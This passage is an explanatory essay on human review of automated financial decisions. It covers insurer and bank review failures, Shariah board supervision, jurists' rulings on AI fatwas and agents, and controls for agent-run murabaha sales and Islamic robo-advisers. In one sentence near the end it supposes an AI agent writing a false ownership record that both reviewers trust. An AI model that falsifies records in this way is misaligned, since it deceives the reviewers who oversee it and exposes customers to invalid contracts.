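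The ruling does not establish that the doctors took 1.2 seconds, because at that stage a judge has to assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true. The judge also narrowed the case. Cigna produced evidence that three of the six plaintiffs' claims had never gone through PxDx, and the judge dismissed all the claims for unpaid benefits. Two plaintiffs were still pursuing the case in August 2026. The two sides proposed in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that the plaintiffs apply by 29 October to represent a wider class of patients. The trial is due to start on 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

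### Predictive models under human review

No court or financial regulator seems to have published comparable findings about an AI agent that failed under human review. The closest cases from 2025 concern predictive models.

UnitedHealth, another US health insurer, has used a model called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients will need rehabilitation after leaving hospital. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the model's estimate. Staff could in principle depart from the model, but the target gave them a strong reason not to.

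Patients' families sued UnitedHealth, alleging that more than 90% of the refusals patients appealed were wrong. UnitedHealth replied that the model only guides care and that doctors decide what the insurer covers. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed the families to argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts, which described decisions as made by clinical staff and doctors. Even if the 90% figure is right, it is not the model's error rate, because very few patients appealed and those who did probably had some of the strongest cases.

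The investment firm Two Sigma trades using computer models that forecast prices, and colleagues reviewed new models before they went live. The SEC found in January 2025 that staff could still edit the models' stored settings after approval. One researcher altered more than a dozen models without authorisation. Some funds earned over $400 million more than they otherwise would have, while other clients lost about $165 million. Employees had pointed out the weakness by 2019, but Two Sigma did not fix it until 2023. It repaid the clients and accepted $90 million in penalties.

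A supplier's update can change an AI agent after approval in the same way. A careful review of the original version then gives little protection unless the bank notices the change.

### Errors that people caught

In April 2024 a Citigroup employee credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that a sanctions check had held up some small payments to Brazil, and the employee had to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field came pre-filled with 15 zeros, which the employee did not delete. A second employee checked the entry and also missed the error.

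A third Citigroup employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught the error 90 minutes after the bank had processed the entry. Citigroup reversed the credit, and no money left the bank. It said its other controls would have stopped the money from going out anyway.

This employee and the trader in 2022 each found the error by looking at its effect on a separate system. The two people who had looked at the $81 trillion entry itself missed the error. A bank that uses AI agents could have someone watch account balances and total payments throughout the day, in addition to the people who approve individual payments. This works only if the bank can still reverse the transaction. Citibank also discovered the Revlon error only after the money had reached other people's accounts, and some of the recipients refused to return it.

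Sometimes a reviewer notices something odd in the request itself. In February 2016, thieves used the Bangladesh central bank's access to the SWIFT payment network to request nearly $1 billion from its account in New York. Reuters reported that "foundation" was misspelled as "fandation" in the recipient's name on one $20 million transfer, and that staff at Deutsche Bank, which was routing the payment, asked Bangladesh about it. Their question stopped that transfer, but the thieves still got $81 million through others. A thief today could use AI to avoid the spelling mistake.

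### What went wrong repeatedly

In the two most expensive approval errors, the reviewers saw what they expected. Citigroup's trader expected 58 million and saw that number with a minus sign. Citibank's staff expected money to leave the bank and saw a warning that it would. An approval screen for an AI agent should therefore show the result of the action, such as the total amount leaving the bank, calculated from a source other than the agent's instructions.

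After the trading failures, Citigroup relied mainly on firmer automatic limits, and the SEC faulted Knight for having none that covered the whole firm. Automatic limits suit mistakes of size because software can compare $444 billion with a limit faster and more reliably than a trader can. But a size limit would not have helped Cigna's patient, whose $350 claim was ordinary. Many errors by AI agents will probably also involve ordinary amounts, such as a $48,000 payment to the wrong account. To catch these, someone has to read the file or phone the supplier, and needs enough time to do it.

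Managers, not reviewers, caused most of these conditions. They chose the number of files, the scorecards and the software, and left gaps in monitoring when staff were on leave. The authorities mostly recognised this. They fined Citigroup, Knight and Two Sigma as firms and made the mortgage companies change how they paid their staff.

### Why failures dominate the public record

Case reports can show how a human check fails, but not how often. A bank that stops a bad payment usually has no reason to announce it, and there is no loss to sue over. Suppose reviewers across an industry catch 9,900 of 10,000 serious errors, and the other 100 lead to lawsuits or fines. The public record would then contain only the 100 failures, even though reviewers caught 99% of the errors.

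Hindsight also makes the missed warning look more obvious than it was. Knight's 97 emails stand out now because of what happened at 9:30, but the staff who received them probably had plenty of other automated messages that morning, most of them unimportant.

Official findings also take years to appear. The UK regulators published their notices on Citigroup two years after the trade, and the first Cigna trial will start more than five years after the refusals that ProPublica described. If an AI agent sent a large payment to the wrong account in the autumn of 2026, the details might not appear in a judgment or notice until 2028 or later. The small number of such cases so far is therefore weak evidence that agents are well controlled.

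Records of near-misses would correct some of this bias. The Financial Times also saw an internal Citigroup report listing ten near-misses of at least $1 billion in 2024, down from 13 the year before. In each, the bank processed the wrong amount but eventually recovered the money. Almost none of these cases had been public. Other large banks presumably keep similar lists.

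## How Islamic finance is supervised by scholars, and what jurists say about AI

An Islamic bank has to catch the same wrong payments and bad loans as any other bank, but it also promises customers that its contracts comply with Islamic law, or Shariah. A payment can go to the right account for the right amount and still be wrong if Islamic law forbids the contract behind it. Payments staff can't decide whether a contract complies, so the bank relies on scholars who specialise in Islamic commercial law.

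### What Islamic law forbids

Most of the scholars' work in finance concerns three prohibitions. The first is riba, which most scholars today define as any interest on a loan, so a bank may not lend $10,000 and require $11,000 back. The second is maysir, or gambling. The third is gharar, which is excessive uncertainty about what a contract covers, as when a fisherman sells fish he hasn't caught yet.

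Applying these bans takes interpretation, because permitted and forbidden contracts can look very similar. Suppose a customer needs a $10,000 car. In a murabaha, the bank buys the car and resells it to her for $11,000, payable over a year. She pays the same as she would have on the interest-bearing loan, but the bank earns its $1,000 by selling a car it owned, and it would have borne the loss if the car had been destroyed before the resale. Software can easily check that the bank bought the car before reselling it, but someone still has to decide whether owning it on paper for ten seconds is enough to count as ownership.

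The ban on gharar takes even more judgment to apply, because it covers only excessive uncertainty. Jurists let a farmer take full payment now for wheat he will deliver after the harvest, as long as the contract fixes the type, quality, quantity and delivery date.

Qualified scholars also disagree. In organised tawarruq, a bank sells a customer metal on credit and arranges its immediate resale, which leaves her with cash and a larger debt. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of jurists from across the Muslim world, ruled against this in 2009, while Malaysia's central bank allows it. A reviewer's detection rate for Shariah errors is therefore meaningful only against a particular set of rulings.

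### From the ruling to the audit

Two organisations write most of the international standards. The Accounting and Auditing Organization for Islamic Financial Institutions (AAOIFI), in Bahrain, publishes rules for individual contracts and for governance. Its murabaha standard, for example, forbids a bank from selling an item before owning it. The Islamic Financial Services Board (IFSB), in Kuala Lumpur, writes standards for regulators and institutions. Its *Guiding Principles on Sharī`ah Governance Systems for Institutions Offering Islamic Financial Services* (IFSB-10, 2009) describe how an institution should organise its scholars' work. Its *Guiding Principles for Effective Supervision of Sharīʻah Governance* (IFSB-31, 2025) describe what regulators should check and recommend that they start by January 2027.

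| Who | What they do |
|---|---|
| Shariah supervisory board | Rules on products, contracts and policies |
| Internal Shariah review | Checks whether staff follow the rulings |
| Shariah audit | Tests whether those checks work |
| National Shariah board, in some countries | Issues rulings for the whole industry |

AAOIFI and IFSB-10 both call for at least three scholars on a supervisory board. Under IFSB-10, the scholars seek consensus and otherwise decide by simple majority. Lawyers and economists can advise them, but members without Shariah training should not vote on Shariah questions. The board's rulings bind the institution, which writes them into its contracts, so a court can usually enforce them as contract terms.

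IFSB-31 separates review from audit. Compliance staff monitor the business, and auditors then test whether that monitoring works. The auditors may not help design or run the controls. The directors are ultimately responsible for the whole arrangement. Institutions should also report every breach of Shariah rules to the regulator, however small.

The legal force of scholars' supervision depends on the country. In Malaysia, the rulings of the central bank's Shariah Advisory Council bind institutions and courts. The central bank issued its policy *Shariah Governance* (2019) under the Islamic Financial Services Act 2013. British regulators leave Shariah compliance to the firm. IFSB-31 suggests that regulators without a religious mandate can still use consumer protection rules, for example by requiring a firm to disclose why it calls a product Shariah-compliant.

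Some of the principles in IFSB-31 would cover AI, although IFSB-31 doesn't mention it. An institution remains fully responsible for Shariah compliance when it outsources work, so a bank could not blame the vendor if its investment software selected forbidden shares. Regulators may also expect an institution to be transparent about the tools and data it uses for Shariah screening.

### Approving a template instead of a transaction

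A Shariah board mostly approves products and contract templates before launch, and staff or software then use them thousands of times. This differs from an approval gate, which holds an individual transaction until a person approves it. The board is more like the bank analysts who approved an agent's fraud rules without seeing the payments those rules affected.

Reviewing a template is an efficient way to find errors that every contract shares. If a murabaha template has the bank reselling cars before it buys them, one careful reading can prevent the mistake in every sale. Three scholars who each spend four hours on a template for 50,000 sales together average less than a second per sale. Cigna's doctors reportedly spent longer than that on each refused claim, but every patient's file is different, whereas the scholars are checking terms that all the sales share.

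A sound template can still produce an invalid sale. If the bank's software sends the customer a binding sale contract at 10:00 and buys the car at 10:05, the bank has sold something it did not own. Scholars won't see this error in the template, so internal review has to find it in the records. A reviewer who checks 100 contracts will notice the error if it affects every contract, but could easily miss it if it affects only 1%.

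Generative AI makes template approval even harder. IFSB-10 lets a board delegate the approval of advertisements and brochures to the institution's own Shariah officers, if it records this in writing. But a chatbot writes a new explanation for every customer, so no one can approve the final text in advance.

### Who pays the scholars

The concern that scholars rubber-stamp products in Islamic finance is much older than AI. Institutions pay the scholars who judge their products, and a board that rejects too many could lose its contract. *Corporate governance and Shariah compliance in institutions offering Islamic financial services* notes that compliance checks rely essentially on arrangements inside the firm. It also identifies an advantage of this, since scholars close to the market can help develop new products if they are competent and independent.

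A few scholars also hold a large share of the seats. In a 2011 count by Murat Ünal of the consultancy Funds@Work, the 20 busiest scholars held more than half of 1,141 board positions, and the top two held more than 75 each. If each of 75 boards met four times a year, a scholar would have 300 meetings, more than one for every working day. A scholar with that many clients can afford to lose one, so the workload may be a bigger problem than the fees. One scholar's mistake can also spread to dozens of institutions.

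The busiest scholars may be in demand simply because of their expertise. Two of them, Mohamed Ali Elgari and Nizam Yaquby, were chairman and deputy chairman of the IFSB's Shariah board when the IFSB published IFSB-31.

The best-known evidence that Shariah boards approved too much is a 2007 estimate by Taqi Usmani, who chaired AAOIFI's Shariah board, that about 85% of Gulf sukuk did not really comply with Islamic law. Sukuk are certificates that give investors a share in an asset or business. In many of them, the issuer promised to buy the asset back at its original price, which guaranteed investors their money much as a bond would. Scholars had approved these sukuk, and AAOIFI tightened its guidance in early 2008. Usmani's figure did not come from an audit, and it doesn't show whether fees, haste or an honest difference of opinion led to the approvals.

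In 2015 Sabur Mollah and Mahbub Zaman found that Shariah boards improved Islamic banks' performance when they supervised the banks, but had a negligible effect when they only gave advice. This suggests that a board's authority matters, but the study measured financial performance, and a bank can be profitable while selling contracts that are invalid under Islamic law.

The standards mainly limit scholars' other ties and rely on disclosure. Under IFSB-10, a scholar is not independent if the institution employed them in the current or previous financial year, or if a close relative is one of its senior executives. But the institution can still call the scholar independent if it discloses the tie and explains its reasoning. The directors appoint the Shariah board with the shareholders' approval, so managers don't choose the scholars who review their work. AAOIFI excludes directors and significant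 shareholders from the Shariah board. IFSB-10 doesn't limit how many boards a scholar can serve on, although some regulators do. Malaysia, for instance, has long barred scholars from serving two institutions in the same sector.

IFSB-31 adds that institutions should tell regulators how they pay their scholars and which outside posts the scholars hold. They should also document how they obtained each ruling and disclose the reasons for it. The IFSB wants to stop institutions from seeking out whichever scholars will give a favourable ruling. In 2009 it found that most boards stated only whether a product was permissible and rarely gave supporting evidence. Published reasons are probably the most useful of these safeguards, since they let scholars whom the institution doesn't pay look for mistakes. None of the safeguards changes who pays the board, but a regulator could collect a fee from every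 institution and pay the scholars itself.

### What the Fiqh Academy decided

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the most prominent collective ruling on AI. The Academy, which is part of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, adopted it in Doha in May 2025. It permits people to develop and use AI by default, under six conditions:

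- Its purpose, use, funding and outcomes are lawful.
- It brings benefit and prevents harm.
- It does not insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols.
- It protects information and preserves public and private rights and freedoms.
- It does not threaten individuals, society or national security.
- People use it honestly and transparently, with proper documentation.

The first condition affects finance most clearly, because a model that prices interest-bearing loans would fail it even if the model were accurate. The last condition gives banks a reason to keep records of what their AI does. But the resolution does not mention fatwas, and none of the six conditions requires a person to review AI output.

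Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues (2026) nevertheless state in *IslamicLegalBench* that the Academy requires qualified scholars to vet AI output on religious matters, but that requirement isn't in Resolution 258. Apart from the conditions, the Academy recommended only further symposiums on AI and a study of whether it could have legal personality. The claim may come from another Academy statement, or from one of the papers that scholars presented at the session, which are not Academy rulings. A bank has good reasons to have its scholars vet AI output, but it should not cite Resolution 258 as the source of the rule.

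### Can software be someone's agent?

The theme of the 12th Doha Islamic Finance Conference, held in June 2026, was AI agents. According to Al Jazeera's *مؤتمر الدوحة للتمويل الإسلامي يقدم توصيفا فقهيا للذكاء الاصطناعي الوكيل*, the conference concluded that AI agents fit wakala, a contract in which one party authorises another to act on its behalf. It also concluded that the rules vary with the form of the arrangement and that no single legal category covers every case.

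An agent in a wakala needs legal capacity, and most jurists think AI has none. Ashaari, Mohd Subri and colleagues (2026), in *Kerangka Fiqh bagi Kecerdasan Buatan dalam Islam*, reviewed 33 papers from the Academy's 2025 session and found that most rejected AI as a legal subject. Islamic law distinguishes the capacity to hold rights and duties from the capacity to perform valid legal acts, which requires reason, free will and awareness. A company can have the first kind because there are people behind it. Ashaari and colleagues say AI has neither and treat it as a tool.

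One solution is to treat the firm that runs the software as the agent. If a customer authorises a bank to invest for her and the bank uses AI, the bank is her agent and the AI is its instrument. If she runs the software herself, she may just be using a tool, with no wakala involved. The distinction affects who pays for mistakes. An agent normally isn't liable for losses on investments that follow the customer's instructions, but is liable if it is negligent or exceeds those instructions. If a customer asked for Shariah-compliant investments and the bank's software bought shares in a brewery, the bank would therefore have to compensate her for her loss.

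Ashaari and colleagues also ask whether a contract is valid if nobody intends or consents to it when the software concludes it. A customer could arguably consent in advance by setting clear limits, much as she would with a human broker. In *A Shariah Analysis on Artificial Intelligence and Its Adoption in Islamic Financial Institutions*, Zulkepli, Muneem and colleagues accept AI as a supporting tool but hold that people or companies remain responsible for its transactions.

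The conference was more specific about endowments, in which a founder dedicates assets to a charitable purpose. It recommended supervised AI agents and proposed writing the founder's conditions into code that nobody can alter, with a human trustee keeping final legal and religious responsibility. Unalterable code conflicts with that responsibility. If a founder leaves a building's rent to an orphanage that later closes, someone has to redirect the money. A trustee who cannot change the code would be responsible for payments they could not correct, and so would lack the causal power that Sterz and colleagues consider essential to oversight.

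The conference's recommendations are not binding. A consultancy, Bait Al-Mashura, organised the conference with Dukhan Bank as a partner. According to Zawya, the head of Qatar's endowments directorate told attendees that AI agents still raise Shariah, legal and regulatory questions that need careful study.

### Why jurists want a person to issue the fatwa

A fatwa answers a question about Islamic law, often for someone in a particular situation. It isn't normally binding in law, whereas a Shariah board's ruling binds the bank. Most jurists who have addressed the matter say that only a qualified person, a mufti, can issue a fatwa.

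The jurists' main argument is that software cannot be accountable for a fatwa. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that whoever issues a ruling is accountable for it to the community and to God. Questions on Islam's *Is it permissible to ask religious questions to artificial intelligence?* allows believers to ask AI for information but not to act on the answer as a fatwa. It cites the Quran's instruction to ask people of knowledge (16:43) and a warning from the Prophet against giving fatwas without knowledge.

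Jurists also object to how AI acquires its knowledge. The scholar Ahmad Kutty (2025) stresses the isnad, the chain of teachers through which religious knowledge is traced to the Prophet. A language model is trained on texts without a teacher who can vouch for its understanding. Its answers also may not identify the school of law they follow, or indicate whether the evidence is definitive or only probable.

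Another argument is that issuing a fatwa takes judgement. The Islamic law lecturer Nurul Iman Mohd Zain writes in Universiti Malaysia Kelantan's *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas* that a fatwa must suit the community it addresses, and that a mufti needs integrity, humility and caution as well as learning.

Better technology would weaken some of these objections. Elmahjub and colleagues found that the models they tested in 2025 often invented legal rules, but later models may do so less, and a chatbot could ask a customer more about her circumstances than a busy mufti would. Better technology would not weaken the objection about accountability, because even an AI that never made a mistake could not answer to God for its rulings. Ma'ruf Amin, a senior Islamic scholar who was then Indonesia's vice president, took this view in VOI's *AI's Sophistication Cannot Change The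 Role Of Ulama In Issuing Fatwa* (2024), saying that a mufti must meet certain conditions and that a tool cannot become one.

### Preparing without deciding

Most of these jurists would let AI find sources, compare texts and organise research. An article on the website of Jordan's General Iftaa' Department, the state fatwa office, says the mufti must supervise the AI directly, review all its output critically and bear the whole religious responsibility. For major new questions, it says the mufti should use AI only to understand the facts. It also forbids a mufti to pass on a ruling without understanding its context and effect.

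This clearly prohibits rubber-stamping but doesn't prevent automation bias, so a Shariah board could also have one member write down their own view before anyone reads an AI draft.

AI also makes it easier to shop for rulings. A product manager could ask a model the same question in 20 ways and give the board only the most favourable answer. When an institution documents how it obtained a ruling, as IFSB-31 recommends, the record should therefore include the questions staff asked the AI and the answers they discarded.

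### The case for a wider role

The best argument for letting AI do more is that scholars already delegate the application of their rulings. Once a board has approved a murabaha template, employees with no religious training apply it thousands of times, and nobody thinks each sale needs a fatwa. Software could apply the ruling more consistently than these employees do, and could check every contract, while an internal reviewer checks 100.

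*Using Artificial Intelligence in Issuing Fatwas* extends this reasoning to fatwas and finds robots permissible because they only relay rulings. Saudi Arabia's Fatwa Robot works this way, according to Elmahjub and colleagues. It uses only already verified fatwas and connects people to a live scholar when those fatwas don't cover a question.

*Al-Ghasali* (2026) describes a system that could handle more varied cases without letting a language model decide. It represents a chapter of Islamic law as a finite set of rules, so that each combination of facts leads to a fixed ruling. The language model only puts that ruling into words. This prevents the model from inventing a ruling, but its wording still needs checking because it could shorten "permitted if the bank owns the car first" to "permitted". The system also needs someone to supply the facts. It can't work out whether holding the car on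 paper for ten seconds counts as ownership unless a scholar has already decided this.

Speed is another reason to give AI a larger role. *AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law* (2026) warns that juristic reasoning takes months to years while medical AI advances in weeks to months, and that no Islamic scholarly body has a standing process for keeping up. A Shariah board that meets four times a year has a similar problem if a vendor updates its model monthly.

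Fazal, in *Islamic Studies Review*, compares the debate on AI with jurists' earlier disputes over using loudspeakers in prayer and the telegraph to report sightings of the new moon. The comparison supports using AI to relay rulings more than letting it make them, because a telegraph carries a witness's report without composing it.

*The Muslim world should develop halal AI ecosystems*, a 2025 opinion article in The National, calls for a council of scholars, technologists and ethicists to give guidance on AI, and raises the question of whether generative models could be certified for use in Islamic finance. Certification would extend scholars' approval from templates to the software that applies them. Any material update would have to suspend the certificate until scholars had tested the new version.

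## Where human review sits in Islamic fintech products

After scholars approve an Islamic fintech product, people still have to decide the cases the approval doesn't cover. How much they have to decide depends on the product. Two common products are a robo-adviser, which automatically chooses and manages a customer's investments, and a murabaha arranged by an AI agent.

### A murabaha arranged by an agent

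Suppose an agent handles the earlier murabaha of a $10,000 car, resold to the customer for $11,000. AAOIFI's murabaha standard, reproduced in IslamicMarkets' *Murabahah*, sets the order of the steps and many of the conditions. A bank could divide the work like this:

| Step | The agent | Fixed rule in the software | A person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Collects the dealer's quote | Stop if the customer has already accepted the dealer's offer or owns most of the dealership | Credit officer judges whether she can afford the car; scholar rules on any new type of asset |
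| Promise | Records her promise to buy | Use only approved wording | Scholar reads any unusual clause |
| Purchase | Orders the car in the bank's name | Pay the dealer directly | Payments reviewer checks large or unusual payments |
| Ownership | Collects the documents | Send no sale contract until the bank owns and possesses the car | Scholar defines possession in advance |
| Resale | Prepares the contract | Fix the price and disclose the mark-up | Customer accepts or declines |
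| Repayment | Collects the instalments | Charge nothing extra for late payment | Internal Shariah reviewer checks completed sales |

If the agent accepts the dealer's offer in the customer's name, she has bought the car herself, and the bank can no longer buy it and resell it to her through a murabaha. IslamicMarkets' *Murabahah Appendix D The Shariah Basis for the Standard* explains that this is so even if she hasn't paid, because payment is a consequence of a sale and not a condition for it. The agent should therefore have no authority to accept offers on her behalf, and the dealer should address the quote to the bank.

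The bank will want assurance that she will take the car. She may promise to buy it, but the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Keeping a Promise and Murābaḥah to the Purchase Orderer* (1988) allows the two sides to exchange promises only if at least one of them can withdraw. A promise that binds both is much like a sale, and the bank doesn't own the car yet. An app could break this rule with one sentence in its terms, such as "we will deliver the car and you will pay for it". Because the app's log could still show every step in the right order, someone trained in Islamic commercial law has to read the terms themselves.

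The customer also has to decide twice. Under AAOIFI's rules, the bank's acquiring the car does not conclude the resale, so the agent must ask her again. If she breaks a binding promise to buy and the bank can sell the car elsewhere for only $9,400, she owes the $600 loss but not the $1,000 mark-up the bank had hoped to earn.

### Selling before owning

If the software sends the sale contract at 10:00 and buys the car at 10:05, as in the earlier example, the sale is invalid under the AAOIFI standard. Without a valid sale, the $10,000 paid out and $11,000 due back look very much like a loan with interest.

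The bank therefore can't keep the $1,000. The Islamic Financial Services Board's 2005 principles on risk management treat income from such transactions as illegitimate, and banks normally purify it by giving it to charity. Scholars have to decide how much income the error affected and whether a new contract can repair the sale. If the software made this mistake in 1% of 50,000 similar sales, the bank would have to give away $500,000. In a text reproduced in IslamicMarkets' *BNM Shariah Standards*, Malaysia's central bank warns that missing an essential condition may invalidate a contract and threaten an institution's safety and soundness.

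Software can prevent this error better than a reviewer can. It can block the sale contract until it has received the dealer's invoice in the bank's name and a document that gives the bank control of the car. AAOIFI accepts some documents as possession, such as a bill of lading or a warehouse certificate. The document should come directly from the dealer or the warehouse, because an agent that can write it could release the contract before the bank has control of the car.

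This lock checks documents, so it is only as good as the scholars' definition of ownership. Suppose that, under the invoice, the dealer keeps title to the car until the bank's payment clears in 30 days. The software has an invoice in the bank's name, but the bank may not own the car. If a café owner wants to finance a year of cloud software, it is unclear whether the bank can possess a subscription and carry the risk of losing it. In both cases the agent should stop and send the question to a scholar. Deferred-payment murabaha of gold, silver or currencies doesn't need a scholar's review, because the standard bans it.

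The bank must also verify that a sale is genuine when the dealer is a relative of the customer, such as a brother. Otherwise the family could sell its own car to the bank for cash and buy it back on credit for more, which amounts to borrowing at interest. Software can flag a shared surname, but a person has to find out whether the car is really changing hands.

Once scholars have ruled on cloud subscriptions, the bank can add the answer to its fixed rules. Abdullah, Shaharuddin and colleagues (2022), in *The Potential and Challenges of Decision Support Systems for Islamic Banking*, found that the main obstacle was finding scholars who could put their knowledge into a form computers can process. Formulas for inheritance and religious alms were easy to code, but approving a financial product took a scholar's reasoning. A member of one Malaysian Shariah committee told them that its work was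 still largely manual, apart from searching a database of 100 books. Language models have since made it much easier to turn a written ruling into code, but a scholar still needs to check that the code matches the ruling.

### How a robo-adviser screens shares

A Shariah-compliant robo-adviser first removes companies in forbidden businesses, such as brewers and conventional banks. It then checks the finances of the remaining companies, builds a portfolio, monitors it and calculates how much income the customer must give away. Software can do nearly all of this every day for every customer. Sa'ad, Alhabshi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robo-Advisory for Islamic Financial Institutions* that a regulator can record and evaluate a computer's advice, but could hardly monitor every private conversation between a human adviser and a client.

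The financial limits are a compromise. AAOIFI's *Financial Paper (Shares and Bonds)* (2021), a standard first issued in 2004, generally bars Muslims from holding shares in a company that borrows or deposits money at interest. Because this would exclude most large companies, it makes an exception if interest-bearing debt and interest-bearing deposits are each no more than 30% of the company's market value, and forbidden income is no more than 5% of its total income. The standard calls for extra effort when a company doesn't disclose where its income comes from, so a person may have to investigate.

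Other screens compare debt with total assets. MSCI (2024) does this in its main Islamic index series, traditionally with a limit of 33.33%, but uses average market value in a second series. The choice can decide whether a robo-adviser may buy a share. Suppose a company has debt of $32 million and total assets of $100 million, and its market value rises from $100 million to $110 million:

| Limit on debt | Market value of $100 million | Market value of $110 million |
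|---|---|---|
| 30% of market value | 32%: fails | 29.1%: passes |
| 33.33% of total assets | 32%: passes | 32%: passes |

The company's debt is the same in both columns. Investors paid more for its shares, and that was enough to make them permissible under the first rule.

The limits also change. Until September 2026, the Dow Jones Islamic indices required a company's debt to be below 33% of its average market value over 24 months, so this company would have passed. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Dow Jones Islamic Market Indices Compliance Criteria Methodology Update* (2026) lowered the debt limit to 30%, effective 21 September, and added a 30% limit on cash and interest-bearing securities. On June data, the changes cut the number of compliant companies from 7,323 to 6,360, so a company could lose its status without borrowing more.

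A robo-adviser that follows these indices also needs each share's history. A share that was already compliant can keep its status with a ratio of up to 32%, but loses it after exceeding 30% at three evaluations in a row. At exactly 32%, the example company would keep its place for now, while an identical company outside the index could not enter. The 24-month average also delays the effect of changes in market value. If the company's market value jumped to $110 million and stayed there, its ratio would take 17 months to fall below 30%.

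### Who chooses the rule

Software should not choose between these screens. An automated adviser that accepted any share passing either test would never have to exclude the example company, and could still call each decision compliant. The provider's Shariah board should therefore name one standard, specify its denominator, data source and averaging period, and approve any change.

In some countries the regulator has made part of that choice. The UAE has required its Islamic banks to follow AAOIFI's Shariah standards since 2018. Pakistan adopts them one by one with its own changes, as in the State Bank of Pakistan's *Adoption of AAOIFI Shariah Standards Nos. 42, 45, 53*. A provider that sells the same portfolio in several countries may need a different rule set for each.

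The choice also affects returns. According to IFN Investor's *Islamic index evolution*, dividing by market value keeps more companies eligible than dividing by total assets, which helps an Islamic fund stay closer to the ordinary market index. This gives a product manager a commercial reason to prefer the market-value screen. The board should know about that incentive before ruling, though it is not an objection to the screen.

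### When a holding must be sold

AAOIFI requires a share to meet its conditions for as long as the investor holds it. If the share cannot meet them, the investor must give it up, though AAOIFI does not specify a number of days. AAOIFI bases the ratios on the company's latest verified accounts, which suggests that a robo-adviser need not sell every time a price moves. The Dow Jones buffer can keep a share eligible through two evaluations above the limit, which a strict reader of AAOIFI might well find too lenient.

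Under the traditional approach of Malaysia's Securities Commission, investors should sell a share that loses its Shariah-compliant status if it is worth at least what they paid, but may hold it at a loss until they can recover their cost. Software can apply this rule or another, but a scholar has to choose the rule before a share loses its status, because afterwards the provider will know which one is cheapest.

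Purification is less open to dispute. Under the AAOIFI standard, the adviser divides the company's forbidden income by its number of shares and multiplies the result by the number the customer holds. If the company earned $1 million in interest and has 50 million shares, that is two cents a share, so a customer with 5,000 shares gives away $100. She owes this even if the company made a loss or paid no dividend, but not if she sold her shares before the end of the financial period. A firm that manages her portfolio must carry out the purification itself, while one that only passes on her orders must tell her how to do it. Neither firm may use the money to pay taxes.

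### When the two reviews conflict

A financial reviewer and a Shariah reviewer look for different errors. If the dealer invoices the bank $13,000 for a $10,000 car, the murabaha may still follow every step correctly, so a scholar has no particular reason to notice the price. The financial reviewer may notice it but miss that the bank sold the car five minutes too early. Together they catch more errors than two people who check the same thing, as at Citibank, but they may rely on the same evidence. If the agent has written a false ownership record, the financial reviewer will take it as proof that the car exists, and the Shariah reviewer will take it as proof that the bank owned it.

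Their aims can also conflict. A risk manager wants the bank to own the car as briefly as possible, because the car could be damaged or the customer could change her mind. For the scholar, bearing that risk makes the profit lawful. The risk manager might also prefer that the customer buy the car as the bank's agent, so that the bank doesn't have to deal with the dealer. AAOIFI allows this only in cases of dire need, and requires an interval between her purchase for the bank and the resale to her.

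With a robo-adviser, the conflict is worst when markets fall. If a company's debt is 27% of its market value and its share price drops by a fifth, the ratio rises to almost 34%. Under a rule based on current market value, the adviser would then have to sell after the loss, possibly at the same time as every other fund using that rule. A financial reviewer may reasonably want to wait. The scholars could set a deadline for the sale and let the financial reviewer choose when to sell before it, but neither should be able to approve on the other's behalf.

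Either reviewer should be able to stop a purchase, because not buying a share rarely does much harm. But stopping a sale could leave the customer holding a share she believes is forbidden. In a murabaha, the best time to stop is before the bank pays the dealer. If someone halts the agent between the purchase and the resale, the bank owns the car and must insure it, store it and perhaps sell it to someone else. Even then, the agent should not finish the resale just to get rid of the car.

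A Shariah board's rulings bind the bank, but a board that meets four times a year can't stop software at short notice. The board's officers inside the bank need the authority to pause a product until the scholars can rule. In Malaysia, the Islamic Financial Services Act 2013 requires an institution that discovers it is breaching Shariah to stop the activity immediately, notify the central bank and its own Shariah committee, and submit a plan within 30 days to correct the breach. The committee can refer difficult questions to the central bank's Shariah Advisory Council.

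### What regulators ask for

Malaysia has no separate AI rules for finance yet. Its central bank published a discussion paper on AI in August 2025, which Rajah & Tann Asia's *Bank Negara Malaysia Issues Discussion Paper on Artificial Intelligence* calls exploratory, and took comments until 17 October. *Bank Negara Malaysia’s Discussion Paper*, from the law firm HHQ, reports that the central bank considered its existing technology-risk policy adequate for the time being. The central bank expected firms to build principles such as accountability and explainability into their use of AI, and offered its regulatory sandbox for testing products that existing rules might block. HHQ thought the central bank might later amend the technology-risk policy to add AI requirements.

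Bank Negara Malaysia revised its technology risk policy in November 2025. The revision aims to manage technology and cyber risk and keep services available, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Bank Negara Malaysia revises policy document on Risk Management in Technology* (2026). Xinhua's *Technology will not supersede trust in financial sector, Malaysian official says* (2026) quoted the bank's governor, Abdul Rasheed Ghaffour, as saying in July 2026 that "responsibility cannot be delegated to an algorithm". More than 70% of Malaysian financial firms were using AI by then. The governor also said that checking whether controls exist is no longer enough, and that institutions must be able to explain and challenge AI decisions, according to Business Today's *BNM Calls Banks To Put AI On The Board Agenda* (2026). For an Islamic bank, that would include explaining why its software classified a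 share as Shariah-compliant. A financial sector plan for 2027 to 2030 is still to come.

Indonesia's position on robo-advisers is less developed. Its National Sharia Council issued a fatwa on technology-based financing in 2018, but Nisa' and Mugiyati (2025), in *Scholars' Views on the Use of Robo-Advisors in Shariah Investment*, found that it doesn't specifically cover robo-advisers and that some Islamic fintech firms had not fully followed it. The scholars they reviewed mostly accept robo-advisers if the algorithm is transparent, screens out forbidden investments and has human oversight. More conservative scholars would not leave critical investment decisions entirely to software, while others would allow wider automation if people can audit it. Nisa' and Mugiyati also describe a condition that the developer or provider be legally responsible for users' losses. This is much stricter than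 ordinary investment law, which doesn't normally hold an adviser liable when a well-chosen investment loses value.

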